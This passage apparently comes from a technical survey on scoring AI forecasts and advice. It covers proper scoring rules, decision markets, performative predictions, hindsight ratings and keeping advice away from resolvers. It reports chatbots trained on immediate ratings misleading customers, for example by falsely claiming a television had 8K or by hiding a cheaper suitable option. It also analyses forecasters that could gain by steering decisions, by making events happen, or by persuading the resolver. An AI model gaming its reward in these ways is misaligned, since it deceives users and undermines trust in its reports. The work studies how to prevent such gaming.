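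The near-tie between the best bots and the professional forecasters could mean that both are approaching a limit, or that AI systems are passing the human level and will keep improving. If the bots improve for several more seasons and score clearly higher than the professionals on the same questions, the limit must be above the professionals' current level. If the two stay level, they may have reached a limit, or they may lack the same information. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because calculating the best possible score requires the events' true probabilities, which nobody knows.

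## Scoring advice when only the chosen action has an outcome

Outcomes are even scarcer for advice than for rare events, because someone who chooses between two actions sees the result of only one. Suppose the café owner can lease a shop beside the tram line (action A) or one in a half-empty shopping centre (action B). If he leases the first, nobody will find out how the second would have done. The trainer then has less to learn from, and an adviser can sometimes improve its score by giving bad advice.

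### Advice as conditional forecasts

To score advice, a trainer needs statements that an outcome can support or count against. "Shop A looks promising" is too vague. The adviser can instead give a conditional forecast for each action, such as a 60% chance that shop A makes a profit in its first year if the owner leases it, and a 10% chance for shop B. It can then recommend leasing shop A.

The owner uses a decision rule to turn these forecasts into a choice. The simplest rule is to take the action with the best forecast. After a year, the trainer scores the forecast for the shop that the owner leased and ignores the forecast for the other shop, which has no outcome.

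### How an ordinary score rewards bad advice

Suppose the true chances of success are 60% for A and 10% for B. If the adviser reports them honestly, the owner leases A, and the expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the adviser reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the owner leases B, and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Lower is better, so the adviser gains by sending the owner to a shop that will probably fail. Its forecast for B is accurate, and its false forecast for A can't be checked because the owner never leases A.

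A language model could learn to underrate A without any intention to deceive. If each rollout led to its own decision, rollouts that happened to underrate A would score better on average, and training would make them more likely. The log score, where higher is better, has the same problem: its expected value is −0.67 for the honest report and −0.33 for the false one.

The cause is the term $p(1-p)$ in the expected Brier score. Unlike an ordinary forecaster, an adviser can change this term, because its report determines which action the owner takes. The term is smaller for B, whose outcome is easier to predict than A's. Under any score that treats success and failure symmetrically, an action that fails 90% of the time is as attractive to the adviser as one that succeeds 90% of the time. As Della Penna notes, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric score can guarantee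 honest advice under this decision rule.

They also proved, more generally, that no score is strictly proper if the decision maker always makes the same choice when given the same forecasts. For example, A might have a 60% chance of success in two situations, while B has a 10% chance in one and 30% in the other. The honest reports differ, but both lead the decision maker to choose A. A's outcome carries no information about B, so each report has the same expected score in both situations. A strictly proper score would have to give each report the higher expected score in the situation where it is honest, which is impossible.

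### Giving every action a chance

Choosing the action at random solves this problem, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. Chen and Kash (2011) proved in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* that a strictly proper score then exists. In the simplest version, the trainer divides an ordinary proper score by the probability of choosing the action that was taken.

Let $p_i$ be the true chance that action $i$ succeeds, $q_i$ the adviser's forecast, and $D_i(q)$ the probability that the decision maker takes the action after seeing all the forecasts. The expected Brier score after the division is

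$$\sum_i D_i(q)\,\frac{p_i(1-p_i)+(q_i-p_i)^2}{D_i(q)}=\sum_i\left[p_i(1-p_i)+(q_i-p_i)^2\right].$$

The probabilities $D_i(q)$ cancel, so the adviser can no longer improve its expected score by steering the decision, only by making each forecast more accurate.

In the example, suppose the owner takes the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. Honest advice has an expected score of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If the adviser reports 5% for A, the expected Brier score for that forecast rises from 0.24 to 0.54, and the total rises to 0.63. Honest advice now gets the lower, better score because the owner sometimes leases A despite the low forecast, and the score for A is then multiplied by ten.

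Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that even when good forecasts show which action is best, the method requires the decision maker to take a different one some of the time. Taking B less often reduces this loss but makes the scores noisier. The last column of the table applies the two-standard-error test from the previous section to two advisers who agree about A but differ on B. One correctly gives B a 10% chance, and the other gives it 20%.

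| Chance of taking B | Overall success rate | Multiplier for B's score | Decisions needed to tell the advisers apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 2 | about 290 |
| 10% | 55% | 10 | about 1,500 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 100 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 59.95% | 1,000 | about 150,000 |

An online shop that tests thousands of small discounts could accept a 1% chance of taking the worse action. A café owner signing a single lease probably wouldn't, and a doctor shouldn't give one patient in a hundred a drug that is expected to harm them. The decision maker must also act on the random draw. If the café owner would refuse to sign if B were drawn, B's true probability is zero and the adviser can steer the decision again.

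Large multipliers would also make training erratic, much as large penalties for unreadable answers do. Suppose eight honest rollouts each lead to a separate decision, and only one leads to B, which unexpectedly succeeds. If B had a 1% chance of being taken, the Brier score of 0.81 becomes a reward of −81, and the other seven rollouts all get an advantage of about 10, however good their forecasts were. Such errors average out only over a very large number of decisions.

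When advisers work for money, the multiplier applies to their payments too. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a form of insurance that moves the resulting risk from the organiser to a third party.

Chen and Kash also give an example in which the scores stay small. The decision maker takes each action with a probability proportional to its forecast, so after honest advice the owner leases A six times in seven. If the chosen shop succeeds, the adviser earns

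$$2(q_A+q_B)-(q_A^2+q_B^2),$$

and if it fails, the adviser earns only the second part, $-(q_A^2+q_B^2)$. Honest advice earns 0.37 on average, and the false report about A earns 0.07. No payment exceeds 2. But the owner leases the worse shop one time in seven, which lowers the overall success rate from 60% to 53%.

### Paying the adviser for success

The decision maker doesn't need to randomise if a good recommendation is enough and the forecasts for rejected actions don't matter. Othman and Sandholm found a score that works when the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. If $q$ is the forecast for that action and $z$ its outcome, the adviser earns

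$$2qz-q^2 = z-(q-z)^2.$$

The right-hand side is a bonus of 1 for success, minus the Brier score. An honest forecast for an action with a true chance $p$ of success earns $p^2$ on average. Honest advice therefore earns 0.36 in the example, and steering the owner to B earns 0.01. The bonus outweighs the lower Brier score expected from choosing a predictable failure.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the score isn't strictly proper. The adviser could report any chance below 60% for B without lowering the score, so the owner shouldn't use B's forecast for anything else, such as deciding whether the shopping centre would be a good second choice if the lease for A fell through.

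Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies advisers who recommend an action and forecast only its outcome, and a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. It shows that an ordinary score can fail badly when an action has many possible outcomes. Suppose the best action is equally likely to lead to any of ten outcomes, while another always leads to the same bad one. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest forecast earns 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so an honest forecaster scores higher by recommending the bad action.

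They prove that a proper score can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the recommended action's outcome, its expected value to the decision maker. This limit doesn't matter when the outcome is simply success or failure, because the chance of success determines the expected value. But an owner who cares about average profit may also want to know the chance of losing more than €50,000. Any score that strictly rewarded an honest estimate of that chance would also give the adviser a reason to recommend shops whose losses are easy to predict.

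Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that every proper score in this setting amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. Under Othman and Sandholm's score, reporting $q$ is like buying $2q$ shares for a total of $q^2$, where each share pays 1 if the shop succeeds. The price per share rises as the adviser buys, reaching $q$ after $2q$ shares. An adviser who believes the shop has a 60% chance of success keeps buying until the price reaches 0.60, which reveals that belief. Owning shares also gives the adviser a reason to recommend the best shop.

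Shares reward the adviser for the owner's good options as well as for its own good judgment. If the only options had success chances of 10% and 5%, even perfect advice would earn just 0.01. This would be unfair to a human consultant, but it matters less with GRPO, because all the rollouts in a group have the same options and the algorithm subtracts their average reward.

### Several advisers

The success bonus stops working when each adviser is rewarded only for improving on the previous adviser's forecasts. Decision markets pay forecasters this way as they take turns revising a shared set of conditional forecasts. Robin Hanson, who proposed such markets in 1999, suggested cancelling the payments for any action the decision maker doesn't take.

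In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the market rates as more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance. If she reports both beliefs, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't changed the wind forecast. If she instead lowers the solar forecast to one-third and falsely reports that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. She then improves the expected Brier score by 1/9 (2/9 on the paper's scale), and the company makes the worse investment.

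Adding a bonus for success makes no difference. The bonus is part of both a forecaster's score and the previous forecaster's, so it cancels when the market subtracts one from the other. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts in a market that always takes the action with the best forecast.

In a market, dividing the payment by the probability of the action taken works, at least for a forecaster who considers only the current revision. The expected payment is then the total improvement across all the actions, regardless of how likely the company is to take each one.

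But random choice alone isn't enough. Chen and Kash show that their proportional rule works for a single adviser but fails in a market. Suppose the market gives two actions 80% and 70% chances of success, and the next forecaster agrees with both. She can still gain about 0.005 on average by changing both forecasts to 75%, because this changes how often the decision maker takes each action and so lowers what she must pay for the earlier forecasts. The market then no longer shows which action is better, and later forecasters with the same beliefs have no reason to correct it.

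Competition between advisers may also stop steering. Della Penna cites a 2024 proposal by Hudson for scores in which one adviser's gain is another's loss. Suppose two advisers both know the true chances for the café's shops, and each earns their own score minus the other's. If one underrates A and the owner chooses B as a result, both advisers earn zero, because both forecast 10% for B. If the owner chooses A anyway, the adviser who underrated it loses on average. This argument depends on both advisers having the same information, and it fails if they agree to lie.

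### Advisers with a stake in the decision

The advisers discussed so far care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers advisers who also care what the decision maker does. In its example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. She asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but he is related to the hall's owner and so may want her to rent it.

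Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, and the rental is worth 0.1 to the forecaster on the scale of the Brier score. If the forecaster believes the chance is 40%, exaggerating to 50% worsens his expected score by 0.01 but gains him 0.1 from the rental. He would exaggerate whenever he believed the chance was between about 18% and 50%.

Boutilier's compensation rule subtracts the adviser's benefit from the payment. For a forecast $q$ and an outcome $z$, the payment is

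$$C(q,z)=S(q,z)-b_{\pi(q),z},$$

where $S$ is any proper score, $\pi(q)$ is the decision that follows the forecast, and $b$ is what that decision is worth to the adviser if the outcome is $z$. In the example, the mayor deducts 0.1 whenever she rents the hall. The deduction cancels the forecaster's private benefit, leaving only the ordinary score to influence his report. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her 50% threshold in advance, as long as she promises to make the right deduction for whatever she decides.

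The mayor does need to know how much the forecaster benefits from each option. If she knows each benefit only to within a range of width $\delta$, he can gain up to $2\delta$ by lying, or up to $\delta$ if she always uses the midpoint of the range. With the Brier score, a forecast that is off by $d$ worsens his expected score by $d^2$. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and she uses midpoints, he has no reason to be off by more than ten percentage points. Such a lie also does limited harm, because it can change her decision only when the true chance is near 50%, where she has little preference between the park and the hall.

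The deduction may also make an honest forecaster prefer to stay silent. If he expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway, he can keep his benefit by giving no forecast. A flat fee solves this without affecting his honesty. In this example, a fee of 0.35 would be enough to cover the 0.1 he gives up and the worst expected Brier score of 0.25.

Training may give a language model something similar to a stake in the decisions it advises on. Suppose a trainer combines an outcome reward with a reward for user approval, and users approve more of advice to go ahead with a plan. The approval reward then favours forecasts that lead people to go ahead. The trainer could estimate the average effect and subtract it, but could not correct for a preference that nobody had noticed.

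Compensation rules don't solve the problem with actions A and B. The mayor can see whether it rains no matter where she holds the ceremony, so she can always score the forecast, but the café owner never sees how the shop he rejected would have done.

### Scoring a recommendation on an outside event

In some decisions, the main uncertainty concerns an event that the decision maker can't affect. Della Penna's decision-value score uses such an event to evaluate a recommendation, whether or not anyone follows it. The adviser earns

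$$v(a,y),$$

the value that the recommended action $a$ would have for the decision maker when the event turns out as $y$.

Suppose the café owner is now deciding only whether to lease the shop beside the tram line. He estimates that the shop will make €50,000 if the line opens on time and lose €30,000 if it doesn't. An adviser who recommends the lease scores 50 if the line opens on time and −30 if it doesn't, and one who recommends against it scores 0. Recommending the lease has the higher expected score when the chance of an on-time opening is above 37.5%, which is also when the lease is worth signing. The adviser can be scored even if the owner ignores the advice, because the score depends only on the recommendation and whether the line opens on time.

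Della Penna proves that honest advice is optimal if the adviser has no other interest in the decision and the advice doesn't affect the distribution of the scored outcome. Advice to a café about its lease meets the second condition when the scored outcome is the opening date of a tram line, because one café's lease won't affect that date. The condition would fail if the tram operator asked the same adviser whether to hire more builders, because following the advice could change the opening date.

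The score also depends on the owner's estimates of €50,000 and €30,000. If the main uncertainty is how many passengers would stop for coffee, he can find out only by opening the shop, so if he doesn't open it, there is again no outcome to score. An adviser could forecast passenger numbers instead, since the operator will publish them whether or not the owner signs, but the owner would still have to guess how many passengers would become customers.

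The decision-value score gives a language model less information than a probability score would. Rollouts that forecast a 40% chance and a 95% chance of an on-time opening both recommend the lease, so they get the same reward. A trainer could add a Brier reward for the forecast of the opening date. The advice would stay honest, because it doesn't affect the opening date either.

### Experiments with learning agents

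*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) tested these incentives on simulated agents that learn from their scores. A decision maker chooses between two urns and wants one of the "red" type. Two-thirds of the balls in a red-type urn are red, compared with one-third in a blue-type urn. Several agents privately receive evidence about the urns and take turns revising a shared forecast for each urn. The decision maker chooses after the last revision, and only the chosen urn's type becomes known.

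When the decision maker chose at random and divided the scores by the probability of the choice, the agents quickly learned to report accurately, and the group trained as efficiently as a single agent that received all the evidence. When the decision maker always chose the urn with the best forecast, the agents learned to manipulate the forecasts, as the theory predicts, but the resulting decisions were often surprisingly good.

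The agents were small numerical models, and their task was much simpler than giving business advice. Drawing a red ball always doubles the odds that an urn is of the red type, so an agent can report well by adding a fixed amount to the log-odds for each red ball and subtracting the same amount for each blue one. The simulation could also produce as many decisions as were needed for training. The results therefore support the theory about incentives but don't show that a language model could learn from the much smaller number of real decisions available.

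None of the language-model studies described earlier trained a model on scores divided by the probability of an action. The forecasting models mostly predicted public events that their answers couldn't affect. The wholesale buyer trained by Bansal and colleagues comes closer to an adviser with shares, because its reward depended on the profit from its own decisions. But its trainers could restart the simulation from the same morning to see the outcomes of rejected actions.

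With real decisions, a trainer could use past records. New rollouts can't change a lease the owner signed last year, so they can't improve their scores by steering him, and the trainer can score all their forecasts for the shop he chose. But the rejected shop still has no outcome, and owners tend to choose sites they expect to do well. A model trained on such records could therefore overrate the sites owners usually reject. A proper score alone doesn't solve this causal problem.

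## When the adviser can influence the rating or the outcome

Even when an adviser has no choice between actions to affect, it may be able to improve its score by winning over the rater, changing the event it has forecast, or influencing the resolver.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself shapes that guess. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether rating advice in hindsight solves this problem.

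The researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers in an online marketplace, diners choosing a restaurant and students choosing an online course. Each customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the listed features, but the customer had to ask about them. Some listings left a feature unspecified, so the chatbot could bluff about it.

Liang and colleagues gave each customer's decision a utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Of the three televisions available, two had 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860, and buying them would score 1 and 0.77 respectively. The third cost $1,010, and its listing didn't give a resolution. A chatbot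 trained on immediate ratings claimed that the third had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended the one at $1,438.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 training examples in which a customer dealt with two chatbots and chose the one that gave better service. In one version of the training, the customer chose between the chatbots right after deciding what to buy. In the other, the larger model first simulated the consequences, so the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement.

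Liang and colleagues trained models on these choices with PPO and with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model directly from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B. Satisfaction ratings, originally from 1 to 5, are rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
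| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. During training on hindsight ratings, both measures rose, but satisfaction ended well below its level under immediate ratings. An honest chatbot sometimes has to tell a customer that no available product is suitable. The restaurant and course settings showed the same conflict between immediate satisfaction and utility, and hindsight ratings again improved utility.

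Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement and chose whether to keep or return it. Finally, all participants gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
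|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a trainer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The other differences were highly significant. But the study covers only ten situations, and the chatbots gave prewritten answers in each.

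The main experiments relied on simulated customers. To check them, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority about the better service in all ten. This is encouraging, but it would happen about 6% of the time even if the true agreement rate were 75%. The chatbots are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show how large the effect would be in current models.

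### Why a simulated outcome can be enough

If the café owner rates the advice straight away, the adviser can raise his expectations, and therefore his rating, by claiming an exaggerated 95% chance that the tram line will open on time. If he rates it with hindsight, a simulator first generates a result of his decision to sign the lease, such as an unfinished line and an empty shop. If the simulator has no access to the conversation, the 95% claim can't make the simulated line more likely to open.

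This works even if the simulator is inaccurate. Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B simulating the consequences of its own advice. Its simulations were less accurate than the larger model's, but training with PPO still produced a positive utility of 0.12.

The simulator's mistakes still matter, because the adviser can influence which action the simulator evaluates. If the simulator wrongly gives shops in half-empty shopping centres an 80% chance of success, training will favour advice to lease one. A hindsight rating removes the reward for raising false hopes, but not the reward for recommending whatever the simulator overrates. The simulator is much more likely to make such mistakes when predicting a café's first three years than when assessing a television purchase, where it only has to compare the product with the customer's requirement.

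The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if each period has a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous period's weight, the error from stopping after $N$ periods is at most $\gamma^{N+1}$ times the largest possible difference between two policies. If the owner gives each month's profit 5% less weight than the previous month's, a one-year simulation could misestimate the difference by up to 51% of that maximum, and a three-year simulation by up to 15%.

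Seeing how the chosen option turned out doesn't reveal which options the adviser hid. In one simulation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and it met the requirement, so the outcome didn't expose the false claim about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues also trained a version in which customers learned the details of every option, which would expose such a claim. Doing the same for real advice would require knowing how the rejected options would have turned out.

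### Forecasts that change what happens

Proper scoring rules normally assume that a forecast can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper. Researchers call a forecast that does affect the event "performative".

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If the AI publishes a probability $q$, the chance of a run becomes

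$$f(q)=q-\tfrac{3}{2}(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9).$$

A forecast is honest here if it matches the chance of a run after publication, so that $f(q)=q$. Three forecasts meet this condition: 10%, 60% and 90%. The table compares them with the two extremes by expected Brier score (lower is better).

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
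| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, and the announcement itself makes a run nearly certain. Even if the AI could publish only honest forecasts, the score would give it no reason to prefer a forecast of 10% to one of 90%, although the 10% forecast leaves the bank fairly safe and the 90% forecast probably ruins it.

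Weaker influence also distorts forecasts. When the forecast with the best expected Brier score lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

$$q-f(q)=f'(q)\left(q-\tfrac12\right),$$

where $f'(q)$ is how fast the chance changes as the forecast rises. The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect or the forecast is exactly 50%.

Suppose builders on the tram line work harder when a public forecast is optimistic, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of opening on time by 0.2 points. If the honest forecast is 70%, the best-scoring forecast is about 77%, which raises the chance to only 71%. The expected score improves slightly, from 0.210 to 0.207. If each added point raised the chance by 0.6 points instead, the best-scoring forecast would be 100% and the resulting chance 88%.

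Changing the scoring rule helps only in limited cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, there are situations in which the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. If the way forecasts affect events varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it is exactly 0% or 100%. These results assume that the forecaster knows how its forecast will affect the event and takes this into account.

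For yes-or-no questions, a trainer who knows how strongly a forecast can influence the outcome, at most, can design a score so that the best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as desired. But such a score penalizes the same error far more at some probabilities than at others, and this imbalance grows exponentially as the trainer demands more accuracy. A model trained on it might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and random linear influence, the best-scoring forecasts under the Brier score were off by 0.10 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors.

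*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of scores that avoids this in a model with audits.

### Holding the outcome fixed during training

The incentive to manipulate disappears if training treats the chance of the event as fixed while it improves the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated training of this kind leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. In the tram example with weak influence, a first forecast of 90% makes the chance 74%. Training then moves the forecast to 74%, which makes the chance 70.8%, and the forecasts soon settle at 70%.

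In the bank example, the same procedure settles at 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above. The final forecast is honest in both cases, but an unlucky first forecast can still lead to a probable bank run. The model does not choose that result to improve its score, and Oesterheld and colleagues emphasise this as the safety advantage.

Backtesting holds the outcome fixed because a new rollout can't change a past event. In live training, a trainer can get the same effect by publishing one forecast and using the outcome to reward other rollouts that were kept private. Those rollouts can score higher only by predicting the outcome more accurately. If the trainer rewards the published forecast itself, it can again score higher by influencing the outcome.

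### Advisers who compete for accuracy

When a forecast affects events only through one person's decision, the forecaster can give a separate forecast for each action. This brings back the problem of steering the decision, and competition between advisers can solve it under strong assumptions. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, extends the idea that one adviser's gain is another's loss to any number of advisers. Each earns its own proper score minus the average score of the others:

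$$S_i=s_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s_j.$$

Here $n$ is the number of advisers and $s_i$ is adviser $i$'s ordinary score for the action taken. As in the two-adviser case, no adviser gains from steering the decision towards a more predictable action.

The decision maker also needs a suitable decision rule. One option is to take the action with the most favourable forecast from any adviser. In the café example, the two shops have a 60% and a 10% chance of success. Suppose both advisers report 5% for the first. Either can gain by reporting 60% instead, because the owner then chooses the first shop and the honest adviser's expected Brier score is better than the other's by about 0.30. If an adviser instead claims 90% for the second shop, the owner chooses it, and a rival who reports 10% has the better expected score by 0.64.

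Hudson proves that with two or more advisers, every equilibrium under this rule leads to the best action and an honest forecast for it. The proof assumes that every adviser knows the true chances. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that achieves this and treats all outcomes symmetrically must make the advisers' scores add up to a constant. Ordinary training on accuracy is therefore very unlikely to create this incentive by accident.

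A decision maker who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can average the forecasts for each action. With two advisers, this also works if the decision maker judges risks consistently, for example by maximising expected profit. With three or more, averaging can fail because all the advisers might underrate the best action so badly that no single honest adviser could change the decision.

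The actions also have to be specific. If the owner asks only about "leasing the first shop", a forecast may still influence how much he spends on fitting it out. A bank forecast is harder still to handle, because thousands of depositors read it and each makes a separate decision.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded each model for its influence on the decision. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Accuracy and results both kept rising when the models competed. In one version, randomly switching off parts of the network made the competing forecasts disagree, and the method still worked. This is some evidence that the advisers don't need identical information,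 but it comes from an artificial task without language models.

### Keeping advice away from the resolver

An adviser can influence how the resolver records an event without changing the event itself. For example, an adviser might forecast that a tram line will open to paying passengers on time, and argue persuasively in its report that people on a free ride count as paying passengers. If the resolver is a language model that reads that report, it may then record a free ride as an on-time opening.

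Della Penna therefore separates the decision from the evaluation. Advice should affect what the café owner does, but an adviser's own report should not affect the resolution used to score it. He proves that honesty remains the best policy if

$$m>D+2L\varepsilon.$$

The left side, $m$, is the expected score an adviser loses by reporting dishonestly when a trusted resolver that never sees the report settles the question. $D$ is the most the adviser can gain outside its score by changing the decision, as the weather forecaster could when a relative owned the banquet hall. $L$ is the range of possible scores, which is 1 for the Brier score. The unlimited log score has no finite $L$, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

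The last term, $\varepsilon$, measures how far the actual resolver can depart from the trusted one. For a yes-or-no question, it is the largest difference in their probabilities of recording "yes". The factor of 2 arises because the actual resolver may under-reward an honest report by up to $L\varepsilon$ and over-reward a dishonest one by the same amount.

Suppose a landlord's commission is worth 0.1 to the adviser on the scale of the Brier score, and the resolver's probability of "yes" can be off by up to three percentage points. The right side of the condition is then 0.1 + 2 × 1 × 0.03 = 0.16. A forecast that is wrong by $d$ loses $d^2$, so the condition rules out lies of more than 40 percentage points. With a perfect resolver, it would rule out lies of more than about 32 points. Smaller lies might still not benefit the adviser, but the condition can't guarantee that.

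The factor of 2 can't be smaller in general, because an adviser can also exploit a resolver's fixed bias. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and an adviser earns 1 for predicting the recorded result and 0 otherwise. If the resolver records "yes" 53% of the time regardless of the report, predicting "yes" earns 0.53 on average and predicting "no" earns 0.47. The gap is 0.06, exactly $2L\varepsilon$. *Future-as-Label*, by Turtel and colleagues, hides the report from the resolver, which prevents persuasion but doesn't remove this bias.

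Giving the score more weight can outweigh the adviser's interest in the decision. Multiplying the score by $c$ multiplies $m$ and $L$ but not $D$, so the condition becomes

$$c(m-2L\varepsilon)>D.$$

In the example, a 30-point lie loses 0.09, and any weight above about 3.3 deters it. If the resolver could be off by five points instead of three, $2L\varepsilon$ would be 0.10, and no weight would satisfy the condition. Raising the weight can then make manipulation more profitable. The same applies when a trainer combines outcome rewards with user approval. Giving outcomes more weight makes approval matter less, but it doesn't stop the model from influencing the resolver.

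Random audits help by sometimes replacing the usual resolver with the trusted one. Auditing a share $a$ of the questions reduces $\varepsilon$ to $(1-a)\varepsilon$. To deter a 40-point lie with $D$ at 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the trainer has to audit more than 40% of questions. The adviser must not be able to predict or affect which questions are audited, or it will lie only on the unaudited ones.

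Trainers can test for influence by giving the resolver the same evidence with and without the adviser's report. These tests can find influence but can't rule it out, so Della Penna recommends limiting what the resolver can see or adding controlled noise to its decisions. His results are theoretical, and he suggests experiments but doesn't report any.

The hindsight ratings in *RLHS* don't fully separate advice from evaluation either. The simulated customer's input includes whether the purchase met the requirement, but it also includes the chatbot's messages, so a charming explanation might still earn a better rating.

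### The case against rewarding long-run outcomes

A forecaster that is rewarded for accuracy benefits when the world is more predictable. Suppose a tram line has an even chance of opening. If the forecaster could get the line cancelled, its best expected Brier score would improve from 0.25 to a perfect 0. Hudson repeats an extreme version of this worry, that dead people are easier to predict than living ones, from Hubinger and colleagues.

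A critic could go further and reject rewards for long-run outcomes altogether. If an adviser's reward is the café's profit after three years, training reinforces whatever raised that profit. Good advice about the lease would raise it, but so might persuading the owner to underpay his staff or spreading false rumours about a competitor. A longer period gives the model more time to use such methods, and the final profit figure doesn't reveal them. An immediate rating is at least based on advice that a person has read.

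This objection is strongest for agents that act for months with little supervision, and much weaker for backtested forecasts, where the model cannot influence the event during training. Even so, Hudson describes ways a forecaster could later come to exploit its influence. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers might keep whichever deployed model scores best, and so unintentionally select for influence. A model trained only on past events might also change its behaviour once it knows that people act on its forecasts, because nothing in its training separated reporting beliefs honestly from doing whatever improves the score.

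Trainers who avoid rewarding long-run outcomes because models might manipulate the world still reward influence, since models can earn high immediate ratings by manipulating the rater. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, chatbots trained on immediate ratings alone learned to mislead customers.

Training on simulated outcomes partly addresses the objection, because the model is never rewarded for changing the real world. However, a realistic simulator would also show higher profits from underpaying staff, and the model could later recommend this to real business owners. A rater can penalize such methods only if the simulation shows how the profit was made.

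Another option is to reward one model for accurate forecasts and use those forecasts to judge another model's plans. Hudson suggests a version of this for training, in which the reward for a proposed action depends on its predicted consequences. The planning model could still learn to propose plans that the forecaster overrates. But it would get no reward for influencing what happened after its plan was approved, and a person could reject a plan before anyone carried it out.

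## Which tasks ever produce an outcome that can be scored

An outcome reward needs an event that a resolver can look up, such as tomorrow's temperature. There may never be an event that settles the merit of a poem. Levy places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability" because people can check a forecast only after the event, whereas a program can check a sum immediately.

The table sorts eight tasks by what would be used to score them, from instrument readings to other people's opinions. The delays are rough estimates of the time from the forecast or advice to the outcome.

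| Task | Observable outcome | Usual delay | What the outcome leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's temperature | Reading at a named weather station | One day | The temperature in other parts of the city |
| An election | Official result | Days to months | Whether the winner will govern well |
| A court ruling | Published decision | Months to years | Whether the court applied the law correctly |
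| A drug trial | Difference between the treated and untreated groups | Years | The effect on any one patient, and harms that appear later |
| Start-up advice | Survival, profit or sale of the company | Five to ten years | How the company would have done with other advice |
| Career advice | Job, pay and reported satisfaction | Years to decades | The career the person didn't choose |
| Choice of a research direction | Findings, citations and practical uses | Years to decades | What other directions would have found |
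| The merit of a poem | Prizes, sales and places in anthologies | Months to centuries | The merit itself, unless merit is only approval |

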